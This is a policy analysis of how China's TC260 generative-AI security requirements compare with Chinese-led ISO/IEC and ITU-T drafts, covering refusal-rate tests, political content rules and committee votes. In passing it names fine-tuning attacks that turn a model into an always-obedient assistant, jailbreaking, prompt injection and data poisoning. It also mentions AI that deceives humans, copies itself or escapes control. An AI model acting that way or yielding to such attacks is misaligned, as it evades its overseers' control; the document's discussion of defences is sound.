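The preliminary item began without Chinese editors. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Recommendation Zoom April 2024 V7* (2024) names five people for it, from the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Norway. The same five appear under the number 25240 that October. Chinese experts could become editors in the group, since Di Tang and Junning Yao became co-editors of a different evaluation project at the April meeting.

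Chinese experts joined the AI work later. Di Tang and Jiazhe Chen are co-editors of 25959. Hanyu Li will become a co-editor of 26160 if the Chinese national body approves, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026). WG 3 agreed unanimously on these appointments.

Both projects were still at an early stage in 2026. The editors of 26160 had until 12 June to prepare a first working draft, on which experts could comment until the end of July. For 25959, the group also asked experts for more examples of attacks on deep learning. A Chinese laboratory with experience of such attacks could get its examples into the standard this way. However, these examples would contribute to test methods, which have little to do with TC260's rules on what a chatbot may say.

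### The missing Chinese proposals

SC 27's published decisions and the available Chinese reports contain no sign of a Chinese-led AI proposal in the subcommittee. This evidence is incomplete, because SC 27 restricts most of its working papers to members, and an idea that a working group rejected in discussion might leave no public record. But Chinese institutions usually publicise the international projects they lead. SAMR's announcement in November 2026 would have been an obvious occasion to mention one in SC 27, but the project SAMR singled out was in SC 42.

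The gap is surprising because Chinese experts lead much of the other work in the group responsible for 27090, which deals with security controls and services. In October 2024, SC 27's list of editors for this group covered 15 projects, and a Chinese expert was the first-named editor of seven. SC 27 also registered five new preliminary items for the group. Chinese experts were to lead three of them, on edge computing, confidential computing and smart cities. None of the titles mentions AI, although confidential computing can protect AI models and data. Alibaba and its partners later proposed this use in SG17.

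Chinese experts also led three of the eight recently finished texts whose editors SC 27 thanked at the same meeting. The three texts cover virtual networks, smart-home devices and identity-related risks. TC260 therefore has people who know how to take a text through SC 27, but it hasn't visibly used them for its AI requirements.

One likely reason is that 27090 already covered AI threats. It was a committee draft by the time SAC wanted a generative AI project, so a Chinese proposal on the same subject would have had to explain what it added. Another possible reason is the subject matter. A requirement to stop a chatbot from producing politically unacceptable answers doesn't fit easily into a committee on information security, even though the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. SG17 also offers a quicker start because it doesn't require a postal ballot. Chinese companies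 that wanted an international project on large-model security had good reason to go there first.

### Objections to new projects in SC 42

SC 42's plenary in Versailles in October 2024 gives a rare view of which countries object to what. TS 25568 was not on the list of decisions. SC 42 must have agreed to its ballot at another time, perhaps by correspondence, so the Versailles objections are not evidence about that project. They do include one to another Chinese-led proposal, for a standard way of describing machine learning models. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record the positions on seven new projects:

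| Proposed project | Editor from | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| Removing identities from training data | India | United States | 1 |
| Data profiles for machine learning | South Korea | France | 0 |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | 3 |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | 2 |
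| Teamwork between humans and machines | Japan | None | 1 |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | 4 |

Britain and the United States each objected to four of the seven proposals. Two of the three Indian-led proposals drew more objections than the Chinese one. Britain and the United States were evidently willing to object to proposals from several places, and they hardly treat India as a technology rival as they do China.

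Britain also objected to giving more time to two existing projects, one with a German editor and the other with a Canadian one. Its delegation may have wanted SC 42 to take on less work and finish it on time. The resolutions give no reasons, so this is a guess, but it would explain most of the British objections without reference to China.

The abstentions look a little worse for the Chinese proposal. Seven countries abstained, more than on any other item: Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, South Korea, Luxembourg and Sweden. Some may have wanted to avoid openly objecting to China, and others may have had no view on the subject. Brazil abstained on all six proposals that needed a ballot, including the Japanese one, so an abstention can reflect a delegation's general practice.

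One Chinese proposal is too few to show how other countries treat China. The records also can't show whether Britain and the United States object less often to projects from their allies, because none of the seven new projects had an American or European editor. The only new item that did was a preliminary study of language processing with an American editor, which passed unanimously but didn't commit SC 42 to a standard. The Japanese proposal passed without objection, but it is also only one case.

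SC 27 held its own plenary in the same week, and nobody there objected to the Chinese-led items, which included the three preliminary ones and a technical report on quantum key distribution, a way of exchanging encryption keys. Members did object to other matters. For example, the United States and New Zealand opposed a resolution about a planned subcommittee on consumer privacy. So in one week the United States objected to a Chinese-led project on AI but not to several on security. It may have been concerned about AI in particular, or only about that one proposal. Preliminary items and technical reports are also easier to accept than full standards.

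India was the only country to disapprove of SC 27's 2025 meeting plan, which included meetings in Kunming and Virginia. It gave no reason in the resolutions.

Despite the objections in Versailles, SC 42 went ahead with the ballot on the Chinese-led proposal on describing machine learning models, and by July 2025 it was an approved work item, ISO/IEC 25623. Britain and the United States may have voted against it again, but if so, too few other countries joined them to block it.

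## How much of TC260's requirements reaches the international drafts

Chinese organisations proposed both TS 25568, the ISO/IEC guidance on generative AI risks, and X.2213, the ITU-T guidelines for securing generative AI services, but the public versions suggest that they put almost no Chinese rules into either text. Both texts cover subjects that TC260 also regulates, but neither public version contains TC260's numerical tests. A few phrases in TS 25568 look Chinese in origin.

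### What TC260 requires of a generative AI service

TC260 set out its requirements in the technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, developed from this document and took effect in November 2025. CSET's translation of the standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has the same title.

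Both documents contain the same list of 31 risks, in five groups:

- eight kinds of content contrary to "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets
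- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or breach of privacy
- two failings that matter in sensitive services such as medical information, namely grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones

TC260 calls content in the first four groups "illegal and unhealthy information". A provider has to keep it out of the training data and then test whether the finished model produces it. The main figures in GB/T 45654 are as follows:

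| What the provider checks | Figure |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | At most 5% illegal and unhealthy information, checked before and after collection |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 random items of each type (text, images and so on), 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of each type, 98% acceptable |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly |
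| Question bank for testing answers | At least 2,000 questions, updated monthly |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 random questions, 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of at least 500; of 300 or more tested, at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | Bank of at least 500; of 300 or more tested, at most 5% refused |

TC260's requirements for the keyword library show its priorities. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks to socialist values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but TC260 sets no minimum for copyright or privacy.

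The figures have less formal weight in the national standard, GB/T 45654, than they had in TC260-003. The 2024 document had the tests in its main text and the list of risks in a "normative" appendix, which made the list part of the requirements. GB/T 45654 keeps the 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent pass rate in its main text, but puts the risk list and most other figures in appendices marked "for reference".

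TC260 also dropped several provisions of TC260-003 from GB/T 45654. The dropped provisions banned training on information that the Chinese authorities block, required providers to assess whether their supply of chips and software was secure, and directed providers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help to make biological or chemical weapons. GB/T 45654 adds checks for hidden backdoors and rules for models that run on phones and other devices.

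Although the figures are in a reference appendix, companies can't safely ignore them. According to SESEC's *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*, providers filing their algorithms with the authorities must assess themselves against these requirements and submit the report.

### The clauses compared

The next table compares GB/T 45654 with the June 2024 outline of TS 25568 and the current public summary of X.2213. "Carried over" means the international text has much the same requirement or objective. "Generalised" means it covers the same concern without TC260's figures or Chinese content. Neither label implies that anyone copied from TC260.

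| Requirement in GB/T 45654 | TS 25568 outline | X.2213 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out content contrary to core socialist values | Generalised: "mainstream social values" | Absent |
| Keep out nine kinds of discrimination | Generalised: fairness and bias | Absent |
| Respect intellectual property | Carried over | Absent |
| Get consent for personal data used in training | Generalised: training data must not infringe privacy | Generalised: privacy as a concern |
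| Make answers fit scientific knowledge and mainstream views | Carried over, in similar words | Generalised: false answers as a risk |
| Label generated images and video | Generalised: mark content likely to confuse people | Absent |
| Let guardians limit children's use | Generalised: avoid causing addiction in any user | Absent |
| Monitor inputs for attacks | Generalised: resist prompt injection | Generalised: prompt injection and jailbreaking |
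| Audit the software used to build the model | Generalised: weaknesses in the model and its environment | Generalised: supply chain attacks |
| Suspend users who keep entering illegal content | Absent | Absent |
| Reject data sources with over 5% illegal and unhealthy information | Absent | Absent |
| Test samples of training data (96% and 98%) | Absent | Absent |
| Keep a library of 10,000 keywords | Absent | Absent |
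| Reach a 90% pass rate for answers | Absent | Absent |
| Refuse 95% of one set of questions and at most 5% of another | Absent | Absent |
| No counterpart | Newly added: models that escape control, knowledge for making weapons, division of responsibility | Newly added: attacks on programming interfaces |

Of the 15 requirements, the TS 25568 outline carries over two and generalises seven. The X.2213 summary carries over none and generalises four. Neither includes any of the requirements that specify a figure.

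The closest match in wording concerns accuracy. TC260 wants a model's answers to fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 outline has an accuracy objective under which content should "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". Both texts treat agreement with established science and with what most people accept as a matter of accuracy. "Objective laws" is the usual translation of 客观规律, a Chinese phrase for the regularities of nature and society, but it is odd English that many readers would take to mean legislation. A Chinese drafter very probably wrote this line, perhaps with TC260's clause in mind.

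The other requirement that carries over, on intellectual property, is much weaker evidence of TC260's influence, because copyright in training data is a concern in many countries and a drafter anywhere might have included it. The labelling rule falls in between. The outline calls for marking content "likely to cause confusion", which resembles a test in China's rules on synthetic media, in force since 2023. But many other governments also want AI content labelled.

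The outline differs from TC260's requirements on malicious users. GB/T 45654 requires service providers to detect illegal inputs and announce that they will suspend users who keep entering them. In the outline, SC 42 calls it unreasonable to hold any single party accountable for what malicious users do. It divides responsibility for risks among developers, data providers, service providers, customers and others, depending on the stage of the system's life cycle.

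X.2213 has become less demanding since it entered the programme. In its 2024 summary, ITU promised both "security requirements and security guidelines", but its June 2026 summary mentions only guidelines. ITU has also removed "abuse violations" from the list of risks. This probably moves the summary away from TC260's rules, because the vague term might have covered users who ask for illegal content. ITU has added jailbreaking and false answers to the list, and the second addition moves the summary closer to TC260, which also wants fewer false answers.

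### A political request under each text

Under GB/T 45654, a chatbot should refuse a request to write a leaflet calling for the end of Communist Party rule.

The 90 per cent pass rate alone wouldn't guarantee a refusal. A question bank of the minimum size, 2,000 questions, needs at least 400 on socialist values, 50 for each of the eight risks. A random half of the bank would include about 200 of them. The model may fail 100 of the 1,000 questions, so it could give forbidden answers to about half of those on socialist values and still pass if it made no other mistakes.

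The refusal test is much stricter. If the provider tests 300 questions, the model may answer no more than 15 that it should have refused. With the minimum quotas, about 96 of the 300 would concern socialist values. Even if all 15 errors were in this group, the model would have to refuse about 84 per cent of them.

TC260 expects a chatbot to discuss Chinese politics within limits, so a model can't pass by avoiding the subject. The other set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The model might have to explain how the National People's Congress works, for example. It fails if it refuses more than 15 out of 300 questions in this set.

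The TS 25568 outline would give a company no clear answer about the leaflet. It doesn't list forbidden political content or specify which society's "mainstream social values" apply. A German company could treat the leaflet as ordinary political speech, while a Chinese company could refuse to write it, and both could say they had followed the guidance. The fairness objective makes a strict reading even harder, because it calls for content that fits "various preferences in society".

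Some of TC260's political vocabulary appears in the outline, but with different meanings. GB/T 45654 lists harm to social stability next to separatism, while the outline's examples under "societal safety and stability" are knowledge for making weapons and help with cyberattacks. "Incitement" in the Chinese list means turning people against the state, but the outline groups it with manipulation and includes encouraging suicide among its examples. Foreign members could accept these passages without endorsing Chinese censorship.

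The public summary of X.2213 does not specify what a model may output, but the standard covers jailbreaking, where a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The same defence can protect a Chinese provider's political filter or an American provider's block on bomb-making instructions. Chinese providers could therefore use X.2213 to help enforce TC260's rules, even if the text contains none of them.

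### Training data

TC260 has a separate standard for training data, GB/T 45652-2025, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It repeats the 5 per cent limit and the two sampling tests. It also requires a company that trains on foreign data to mix in a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same batch, but doesn't give a figure.

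Another rule would be hard to apply anywhere. Data of the same type must come from several sources, each supplying at least 1 per cent. Taken literally, this allows at most 100 sources of, say, Chinese text. GB/T 45654 counts a single domain name as a source, and an ordinary web crawl covers far more than 100 domains. The chapter on assessment refers instead to each *kind* of source, and a company could easily meet that requirement. A foreign committee would probably ask TC260 which wording applies before considering the clause.

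The public draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), already had the list of political risks, but its requirements did not yet include the 5 per cent limit, the minimum share or the rule on domestic data. According to CSET's introduction to the translation, the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

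China Unicom's data security item, X.sg-GenAId, entered ITU-T's programme in September 2025, five months after SAC published the final Chinese standard. The company could have drawn on that standard, but none of the standard's limits appears in the ITU summary. X.sg-GenAId also takes its stages from an ISO/IEC standard, whereas TC260 organises its requirements around collecting, preparing and using data. The summary gives the item's aim as "security and compliance", which leaves each company to follow the law where it operates.

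X.GenAI-FT, on fine-tuning, has a little more in common with TC260's standard, GB/T 45652, but covers a different risk. Under GB/T 45652, a company fine-tuning a model has to remove known illegal or unhealthy content from its training examples. X.GenAI-FT covers the risk that new examples could weaken the model's existing safeguards. According to the ITU summary, an attacker could do this with harmful examples or by giving the model a new identity, such as an assistant that always obeys.

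TC260's standard and the international draft overlap on poisoned data, meaning examples planted to make the model misbehave. TC260 makes filters for illegal content compulsory, but it only recommends checking for poisoned data, and its assessors may skip that item.

### Signs of a common origin

Some of the same companies worked on both TC260's texts and the international drafts. China Unicom and Alibaba Cloud helped to draft TC260-003, and Alibaba Cloud also worked on both national standards. China Unicom proposed X.2213 three weeks before TC260 published TC260-003, so it probably knew TC260's text by then.

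Some people may also have worked on both the TC260 documents and the international drafts. The drafters of TC260-003 include Chen Yang, Tao Ye and Zhao Yunwei. The first two names match editors of X.2213 in 2024, and the third matches an editor of X.GenAI-FT. An Qing, a drafter of GB/T 45654, has the same name as the Alibaba expert who leads TS 25568. Chen Yang is a common name, but it is unlikely that all four matches are coincidences. Tao Ye is last in TC260's list of people and China Unicom is last in its list of organisations, which is also consistent with the Tao Ye in both records being the same person.

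These people would have known TC260's requirements in detail, but that doesn't show that they used them abroad. Similar wording is also weak evidence, unless the wording is unusual. For example, the new title of X.sg-GenAId shares the word "processing" with GB/T 45652, but the word is too common in data protection to suggest borrowing.

The best evidence that an international draft took a requirement from TC260 would be an arbitrary detail that two drafters wouldn't invent independently. GB/T 45654 has several. For example, users must be able to stop a company from training on what they type, and if the service offers this as a menu option, they should be able to reach it in no more than four clicks. If the full text of X.2213 had the same four-click limit, it would be hard to deny that the limit came from TC260.

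Nobody outside the committees can currently check how much of TC260's requirements reaches the international drafts. The public summary of X.2213 has fewer than 200 words, and ITU (2026) restricts the full text to members. The outline of TS 25568 is more than two years old, and the chapters where tests would normally go were still empty in it. SC 42 may have added some of TC260's tests to the committee draft of May 2026. That would be surprising in a guidance document, but it can't be ruled out from the public texts.

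### Why the tests stayed at home

Much of the overlap probably comes from sources that drafters everywhere use. Some of the wording in the TS 25568 outline very likely comes from a draft list of generative AI risks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in April 2024, two months before the date on the outline. One of NIST's categories is "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content", and the outline contains the same phrase. The outline also uses NIST's abbreviation once, in "GAI systems", without defining it, although it writes "generative AI systems" everywhere else.

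X.GenAI-FT also draws on American work. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, most of them at American universities, described "harmful examples demonstration" and "identity shifting" attacks in a 2023 paper on fine-tuning, and both terms appear in ITU's summary. TC260-003 mentioned malware and biological or chemical weapons before NIST's draft appeared, so the Chinese experts didn't need NIST to suggest those subjects, but the international drafts use the American terms.

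The proposers may have left out the missing material to win support. TS 25568 needed votes and experts from other countries, so SAC had reason to leave out TC260-003, a Chinese document that political censors also use. The ballot form called for relevant national standards and regulations, but ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed only ISO/IEC documents, although TC260-003 had been public for eight months by then.

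There is no direct evidence that the proposer removed political content from the draft. Showing this would require an early draft with the content and a later one without it, and no such pair is public. The outline attached to the ballot form still had the phrase about "mainstream social values", which a proposer trying not to put off foreign voters would probably have removed first.

The type of document explains the missing figures better. SAC proposed guidance and China Unicom proposed guidelines, and such texts usually tell companies what to consider without setting a pass mark. The many uses of "shall" in the draft guidelines X.LLMCC show that committee rules don't forbid precise obligations. But TC260's pass rates would be hard to standardise anyway, because each provider writes its own test questions. A score of 90 per cent on easy questions could be less meaningful than a score of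 80 per cent on hard ones.

TC260's tests also depend on Chinese law. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) matches TC260's generative AI standards to articles of China's Interim Measures. The basic requirements support Article 17, which requires services able to influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. TC260-003 defines "illegal and unhealthy information" by reference to another Chinese regulation. An international committee would have to replace that definition, which would change what the test measures.

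The companies that write the drafts have little reason to change this. A Chinese provider must maintain a keyword library and update it weekly to do business at home, but it would gain nothing by doing the same in Brazil or Germany, where no regulator asks for it. It can use a recognised text to help sell its products abroad, and the form for TS 25568 lists "market acceptance" among the benefits for large companies.

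The outline's treatment of malicious users fits this explanation best. It says that these users are hard to manage at the model level and that the platform or service provider should manage them. This is reasonable, because the company running a chatbot can see who its users are and suspend them. It also suits Alibaba when it supplies models that other companies build into their own services. Alibaba runs services too, so it would still have some responsibility, but it isn't obvious that TC260 or CAC needed this clause.

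## What foreign participants and outside analysts report

### Foreign companies in Working Group 9

At least five of the 89 organisations in Working Group 9, where TC260 drafts its AI security standards, belong to foreign companies. In spring 2026 SESEC named the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm among the members.

TC260 had invited applications for membership on 20 March, only 11 days before its standards week in Zhuhai. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026), an applicant must be a legal person registered in China, work in the group's field and accept TC260's articles and rules. Siemens can therefore join only through its Chinese subsidiary. A European AI developer with no company in China has to wait for a public draft before it can comment.

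A member can volunteer to help write a standard. If it joins the drafting, it sees the text before each meeting and can argue for changes. Membership doesn't give it a vote in ISO/IEC.

Formally, foreign companies in China have the same rights in standards work as Chinese companies. *Foreign-funded Enterprises Participate in The Work of China Standardization*, a set of bilingual slides on Chinese policy, cites a 2017 notice in which the State Council promised them fair participation.

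American companies describe less equal access. In the US-China Business Council's *Standards Setting in China*, member companies reported that many chances to contribute were in practice by invitation only. Chinese participants sometimes met without the foreign firms, and some working groups didn't admit foreign firms at all. According to the council's *USCBC Recommendations on Standards*, access problems were most common early in drafting, when a participant has the most influence on a text. But the council has also reported that its members saw "significant improvement" in recent years. These reports concern Chinese standards committees in general, and Working Group 9 may be better or worse.

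The US Trade Representative has relayed a more serious complaint, that Chinese officials sometimes pressed foreign companies to license their technology on poor terms if they wanted to take part in standards-setting. The office's text, which the National Law Review reproduces, doesn't name the companies or committees, so it is unclear whether TC260 was involved. Standards-setting was still among the office's concerns about China in 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

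Foreign companies say little in public about their participation in TC260. Microsoft and Cisco confirmed that they had joined when TC260 first admitted foreign members, according to The Paypers' *China takes new move in drafting cybersecurity rules*, but this does not show what they achieved. Chambers of commerce are more outspoken, perhaps because no single firm has to put its name to a criticism. The European Chamber's *Information and Communication Technology Working Group and Cybersecurity Sub-Working Group Submitted Comments* (2024) records that members wrote to TC260 about inconsistencies and unclear guidelines in its draft standard on labelling training data for generative AI. In 2026 the American Chamber of Commerce in China was still asking the authorities to consult foreign companies more widely on AI, according to Caixin Global's *US Firms in China Face Rising Compliance Burdens,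 AmCham China Says* (2026).

Criticism sometimes changes a draft. In 2024 TC260 dropped its rule that companies must build on a registered foundation model after industry and experts complained, though nobody has reported whether foreign firms were among them. Stopping a project looks much harder. In Zhuhai some participants argued that it was too early for a mandatory standard on AI agents, but SAC ordered one anyway in June. For chatbots that imitate human companions, SESEC considered a mandatory standard inevitable once CAC had issued its regulation in April. Members can still debate the requirements, as they did over how such a chatbot should delete stored information about a user, but they can do little about whether companies will have to comply.

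The group's size also limits what any one member can do in a full meeting. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed standards at the second full meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. Even if they had spent both days on these standards, each would have had about an hour. A foreign company that wants to change a clause therefore needs a place in the small team that drafts it.

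### SESEC's reports from TC260

SESEC is the best regular source in English on TC260, partly because it attends the meetings. SESEC (2026) published the agendas of the sessions it attended in Zhuhai, so readers can see which parts of its report are based on its own observation. It counted eight speeches in the plenary session, four of them on AI.

The European Commission, the European Free Trade Association's secretariat and the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) fund the SESEC project. According to SESEC, the job of its expert, Betty Xu, is to promote European and international standards in China, improve contacts with Chinese officials and collect information on Chinese rules. The project is thus meant to bring standards into China, and its readers are mostly Europeans who want to sell there. Because it depends on Chinese committees for access, its publications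 may be less critical than a delegate's private comments.

SESEC concluded that the week in Zhuhai "signals China's growing role as a rule-maker in AI security standardization", but the consequences it listed were mostly about market access. It said European companies would face new mandatory standards and a cybersecurity label for connected products, and advised them to follow the work and manage their compliance. SESEC also expected the rules to have lasting effects "both domestically and globally", but did not explain how they would spread.

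Chinese security standards could spread abroad through product design. A manufacturer that has to build an emergency shutdown into its AI agents for China may find it cheaper to ship the same agents everywhere. This is less likely for a political keyword filter, which a company can switch off outside China.

SESEC interpreted the presence of foreign members in Working Group 9 as a sign of "growing international engagement", but companies may have other reasons to join. Dell (China), for example, has to know what Chinese customers and regulators will demand, which would be a reason to join even if its parent company disliked China's proposals abroad.

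SESEC also describes foreign influence on Chinese standards. In Zhuhai, TC260's data security group discussed a guideline for protecting the personal information of people who use AI. SESEC wrote that the proposal matched European privacy law, the EU's AI Act, an American risk framework and an ISO/IEC standard, and would help bring China's rules into line with global practice. The draft still keeps TC260's own rule that users must be able to opt out of having their data used for training within four clicks. If China later proposed this text abroad, foreign members would recognise much of it because the ideas had come from them.

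Some of SESEC's reports are second-hand. For its account of TC260's September 2025 week in Kunming, SESEC cites articles on the Chinese platform WeChat. It says foreign experts attended from countries including Germany, the United States, Britain and France. SESEC describes the event as a way to coordinate China's agenda with "global stakeholders" but doesn't quote any of the visitors.

Official news relayed by outside observers can be useful but inaccurate. In June 2026, SG17 agreed to start work on a standard for connected vehicle security, which ITU (2026) lists among that month's new work items. But SESEC (2026), relying on a SAC announcement, reported that a Chinese specification on the subject had already become an ITU standard. The announcement was still useful because it named the Chinese text behind the proposal, a specification from the China Society of Automotive Engineers. SAC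 is evidently willing to publicize such links. No similar announcement is known for the generative AI proposals, which is weak evidence that those drafts are not based directly on TC260's standards.

### What delegates have said in public

The most direct testimony about Chinese AI proposals comes from Arnaud Taddei, the Broadcom strategist who chairs SG17. He told TelecomTV, apparently in late 2025, that he had seen the United States, Canada and Britain help China establish its AI work items at his first full meeting "simply because they were good". China in turn helped Western members with STIX and TAXII, two specifications for sharing information about cyberattacks. Some members had considered terms such as "threat actor" unsuitable for a United Nations text. Taddei said he had seen no geopolitical problem in the group.

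Taddei attended the meetings, and his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that Western governments oppose Chinese AI proposals on principle. It is weaker evidence that the proposals were good. As chair, he has an incentive to describe his committee as harmonious, and he complained in the same interview that ITU promotes itself badly.

At Taddei's first full meeting, in April 2025, SG17 accepted the Chinese proposal on fine-tuning generative AI models. Its only supporter from outside China was his employer, Broadcom Europe. Taddei didn't say which items he meant, so he may have been praising a proposal that his own company supported.

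The help may also have been part of an exchange. A delegation that needs Chinese support for a text on cyberattacks might help with a Chinese text on AI even if it doesn't think highly of that text. The standard for accepting new projects was also low, since by Taddei's count SG17 accepted 40 of the 46 proposed at that meeting, or 87 per cent.

Taddei said that when he became chair, China asked him to promote SG17 in the West because "they need to have evidence that we are doing global standards". Most of the group's active members are Asian, and a text that only Chinese and Korean organisations have worked on is harder to present as a world standard. Taddei then recruited Amazon, among others, and Google began to propose its own work. Western companies that take part can improve a Chinese draft, but their presence also makes the result look more international, whether or not they changed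 anything.

The interview predates June 2026, when SG17 declined to approve a watermarking text that had Chinese backers, so Taddei's remark about geopolitics doesn't cover that decision.

Statements by national delegations are harder to find. Britain and the United States recorded objections to a Chinese-led project in SC 42 in 2024, but the minutes omit their reasons. European standards officials have been friendlier in public. In July 2026 Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, gave a keynote at a standards forum during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. CEN-CENELEC (2026) presented his visit as strengthening European engagement with China. However, he spoke about the development of Europe's own standards, so the speech is evidence of good relations but not an endorsement of any Chinese draft.

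Confidentiality explains much of the silence. In December 2025, for example, SG17 wrote to another ITU study group about the new Chinese item on data interaction in generative AI. The public page for ITU's *LS/o on new work item X.rg-dis* (2025) shows the letter's title, date and file size, but only ITU account holders can open the letter. SC 27 also restricts most of its working papers. Delegates normally criticize a draft in comments that outsiders never see, but they can praise one in an interview without upsetting anyone. The public record is therefore probably more favorable to Chinese proposals than the discussions were.

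Some potential critics also stayed away for legal reasons. The US government put Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), an American think tank, many American companies then left international working groups where Huawei was active because they feared that sharing unpublished technical information with its engineers would break the law. The government later allowed such sharing for some standards work, and companies asked for a broader exemption. American members still submit very few papers to SG17. The lack of an American objection in the record may only mean that few Americans were there to object.

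### Carnegie and Geopolitechs on the Framework

Analysts outside the committees have written more about the AI Safety Governance Framework than about the ISO/IEC and ITU-T drafts, probably because anyone can download it. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treat version 2.0 of the framework as evidence of what Chinese experts think about AI risk. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment, and Singer also convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts.

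The list of contributors supports their reading. It includes leading research laboratories, universities, institutes close to the government, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. If these contributors agreed to include terrorists' use of AI to learn about weapons, or the loss of human control over AI, then people in China beyond a few academics share these worries.

It is harder to tell from the Framework how much each risk matters to the state. Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in it, and note that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far. They also find some countermeasures thin. TC260 proposed little more than better assessment to address the danger that flaws in an open model will spread to everything built on it.

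Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 wrote the Framework mainly for Chinese officials and companies, and that abroad China hopes to "lead by example". The official English translation and the stated aim of consensus among governments suggest a foreign audience. But TC260 released version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week, a domestic event, and China presented a different AI initiative at the UN General Assembly a week later.

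The timing is not very strong evidence, because TC260 has released every version in September and may just be keeping to its calendar. TC260's next steps are more convincing. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, it called for organisations to help write a national standard for grading AI risks, and by spring 2026 a draft was open for comment. Nothing comparable has followed abroad. This also bears out the paper's prediction that China would turn the Framework into detailed standards faster than the United States did with its own voluntary framework.

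According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CAC became cautious about issuing new binding rules after its regulation on generative AI, and yearly updates of the Framework let it keep its influence in the meantime. On this view, TC260 publishes new versions partly so that CAC remains the body that other ministries and companies consult on AI risk.

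This is an inference from CAC's behaviour, since no official has publicly stated such a motive, but it explains why TC260 replaces the text so often. A committee that mainly wanted foreign governments to cite the Framework would probably replace it less often. The yearly updates have continued, but the caution about binding rules didn't last. CAC regulated companion chatbots in April 2026 and has proposed the mandatory standard for AI agents.

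Geopolitechs also expected CAC to concentrate on domestic rules and leave diplomacy to the new World AI Cooperation Organization. The Framework now mentions that organisation, which is consistent with this expectation. TC260's creation of a study group to support Chinese proposals abroad is less consistent with it, unless standards are treated as separate from diplomacy. A year earlier, Geopolitechs had headlined its article on version 1.0 "China Unveils AI Safety Governance Framework to Lead Global Standards", so its emphasis has since moved towards domestic politics.

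### Worries about China's wider role

Other analysts see Chinese standards work as an attempt to gain power over the rules. Most write about standards in general, so their conclusions apply to AI security only if the same is true there.

*China's rise as a standards power*, from the Dutch institute Clingendael, describes a gradual strategy in which China signs agreements on standards with partner countries. By September 2019 it had 90 of them with 52 countries and regions. A partner that uses Chinese standards at home then has a reason to support them in ISO or ITU. European and other practitioners also reported that countries coordinated their votes with China, although the rules forbid it.

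There is little sign so far that partner governments back Chinese AI security proposals as a bloc. None is known to support any of the nine Chinese items in SG17. When SC 42 discussed a Chinese-led project on describing machine learning models, seven countries abstained, which a disciplined bloc would not do. The ballot on the generative AI risk guidance could be different, but its country-by-country results aren't public.

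How powerful China looks in ISO depends on what one counts. Clingendael's figures for March 2025 cover committees that a country takes part in and secretariats, which run a committee's work:

| Country | Committees | Secretariats |
|---|---|---|
| China | 778 | 90 |
| Germany | 721 | 134 |
| United Kingdom | 702 | 76 |
| Japan | 665 | 84 |
| France | 651 | 82 |
| United States | 562 | 92 |

Clingendael reports that China takes part in more committees than any other country. It also ranks China second for secretariats, but its own figures put China third, just behind the United States. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) calls China the most active participant across ISO and IEC, and reports that China's leadership posts have multiplied.

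Fuchs (2024), in *Cooperation and Contestation*, answers that rich Western countries and their allies still hold most of the leading positions, in what he calls an "exclusive club". The table supports him, since the five other countries together have 468 secretariats, more than five times China's total. China's rapid rise from a low base can alarm the countries that have traditionally led standards work even while they still hold most of the leading positions.

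The US government takes a more negative view. Its trade office wrote in 2026 that Chinese industrial plans "target industries for domination by Chinese companies", according to New Kerala (2026). That may be a fair account of the plans, but the quotation is about industries rather than security standards, and China would need more than ambition to win a ballot in SC 27.

Standards practitioners told Clingendael that Chinese organisations sometimes put quantity before quality, and that the volume of their papers could slow or overwhelm committees. Chinese central and regional governments reportedly pay companies that lead standards projects, which would encourage them to put quantity first. The overlapping generative AI items in SG17 look like a mild case of this problem.

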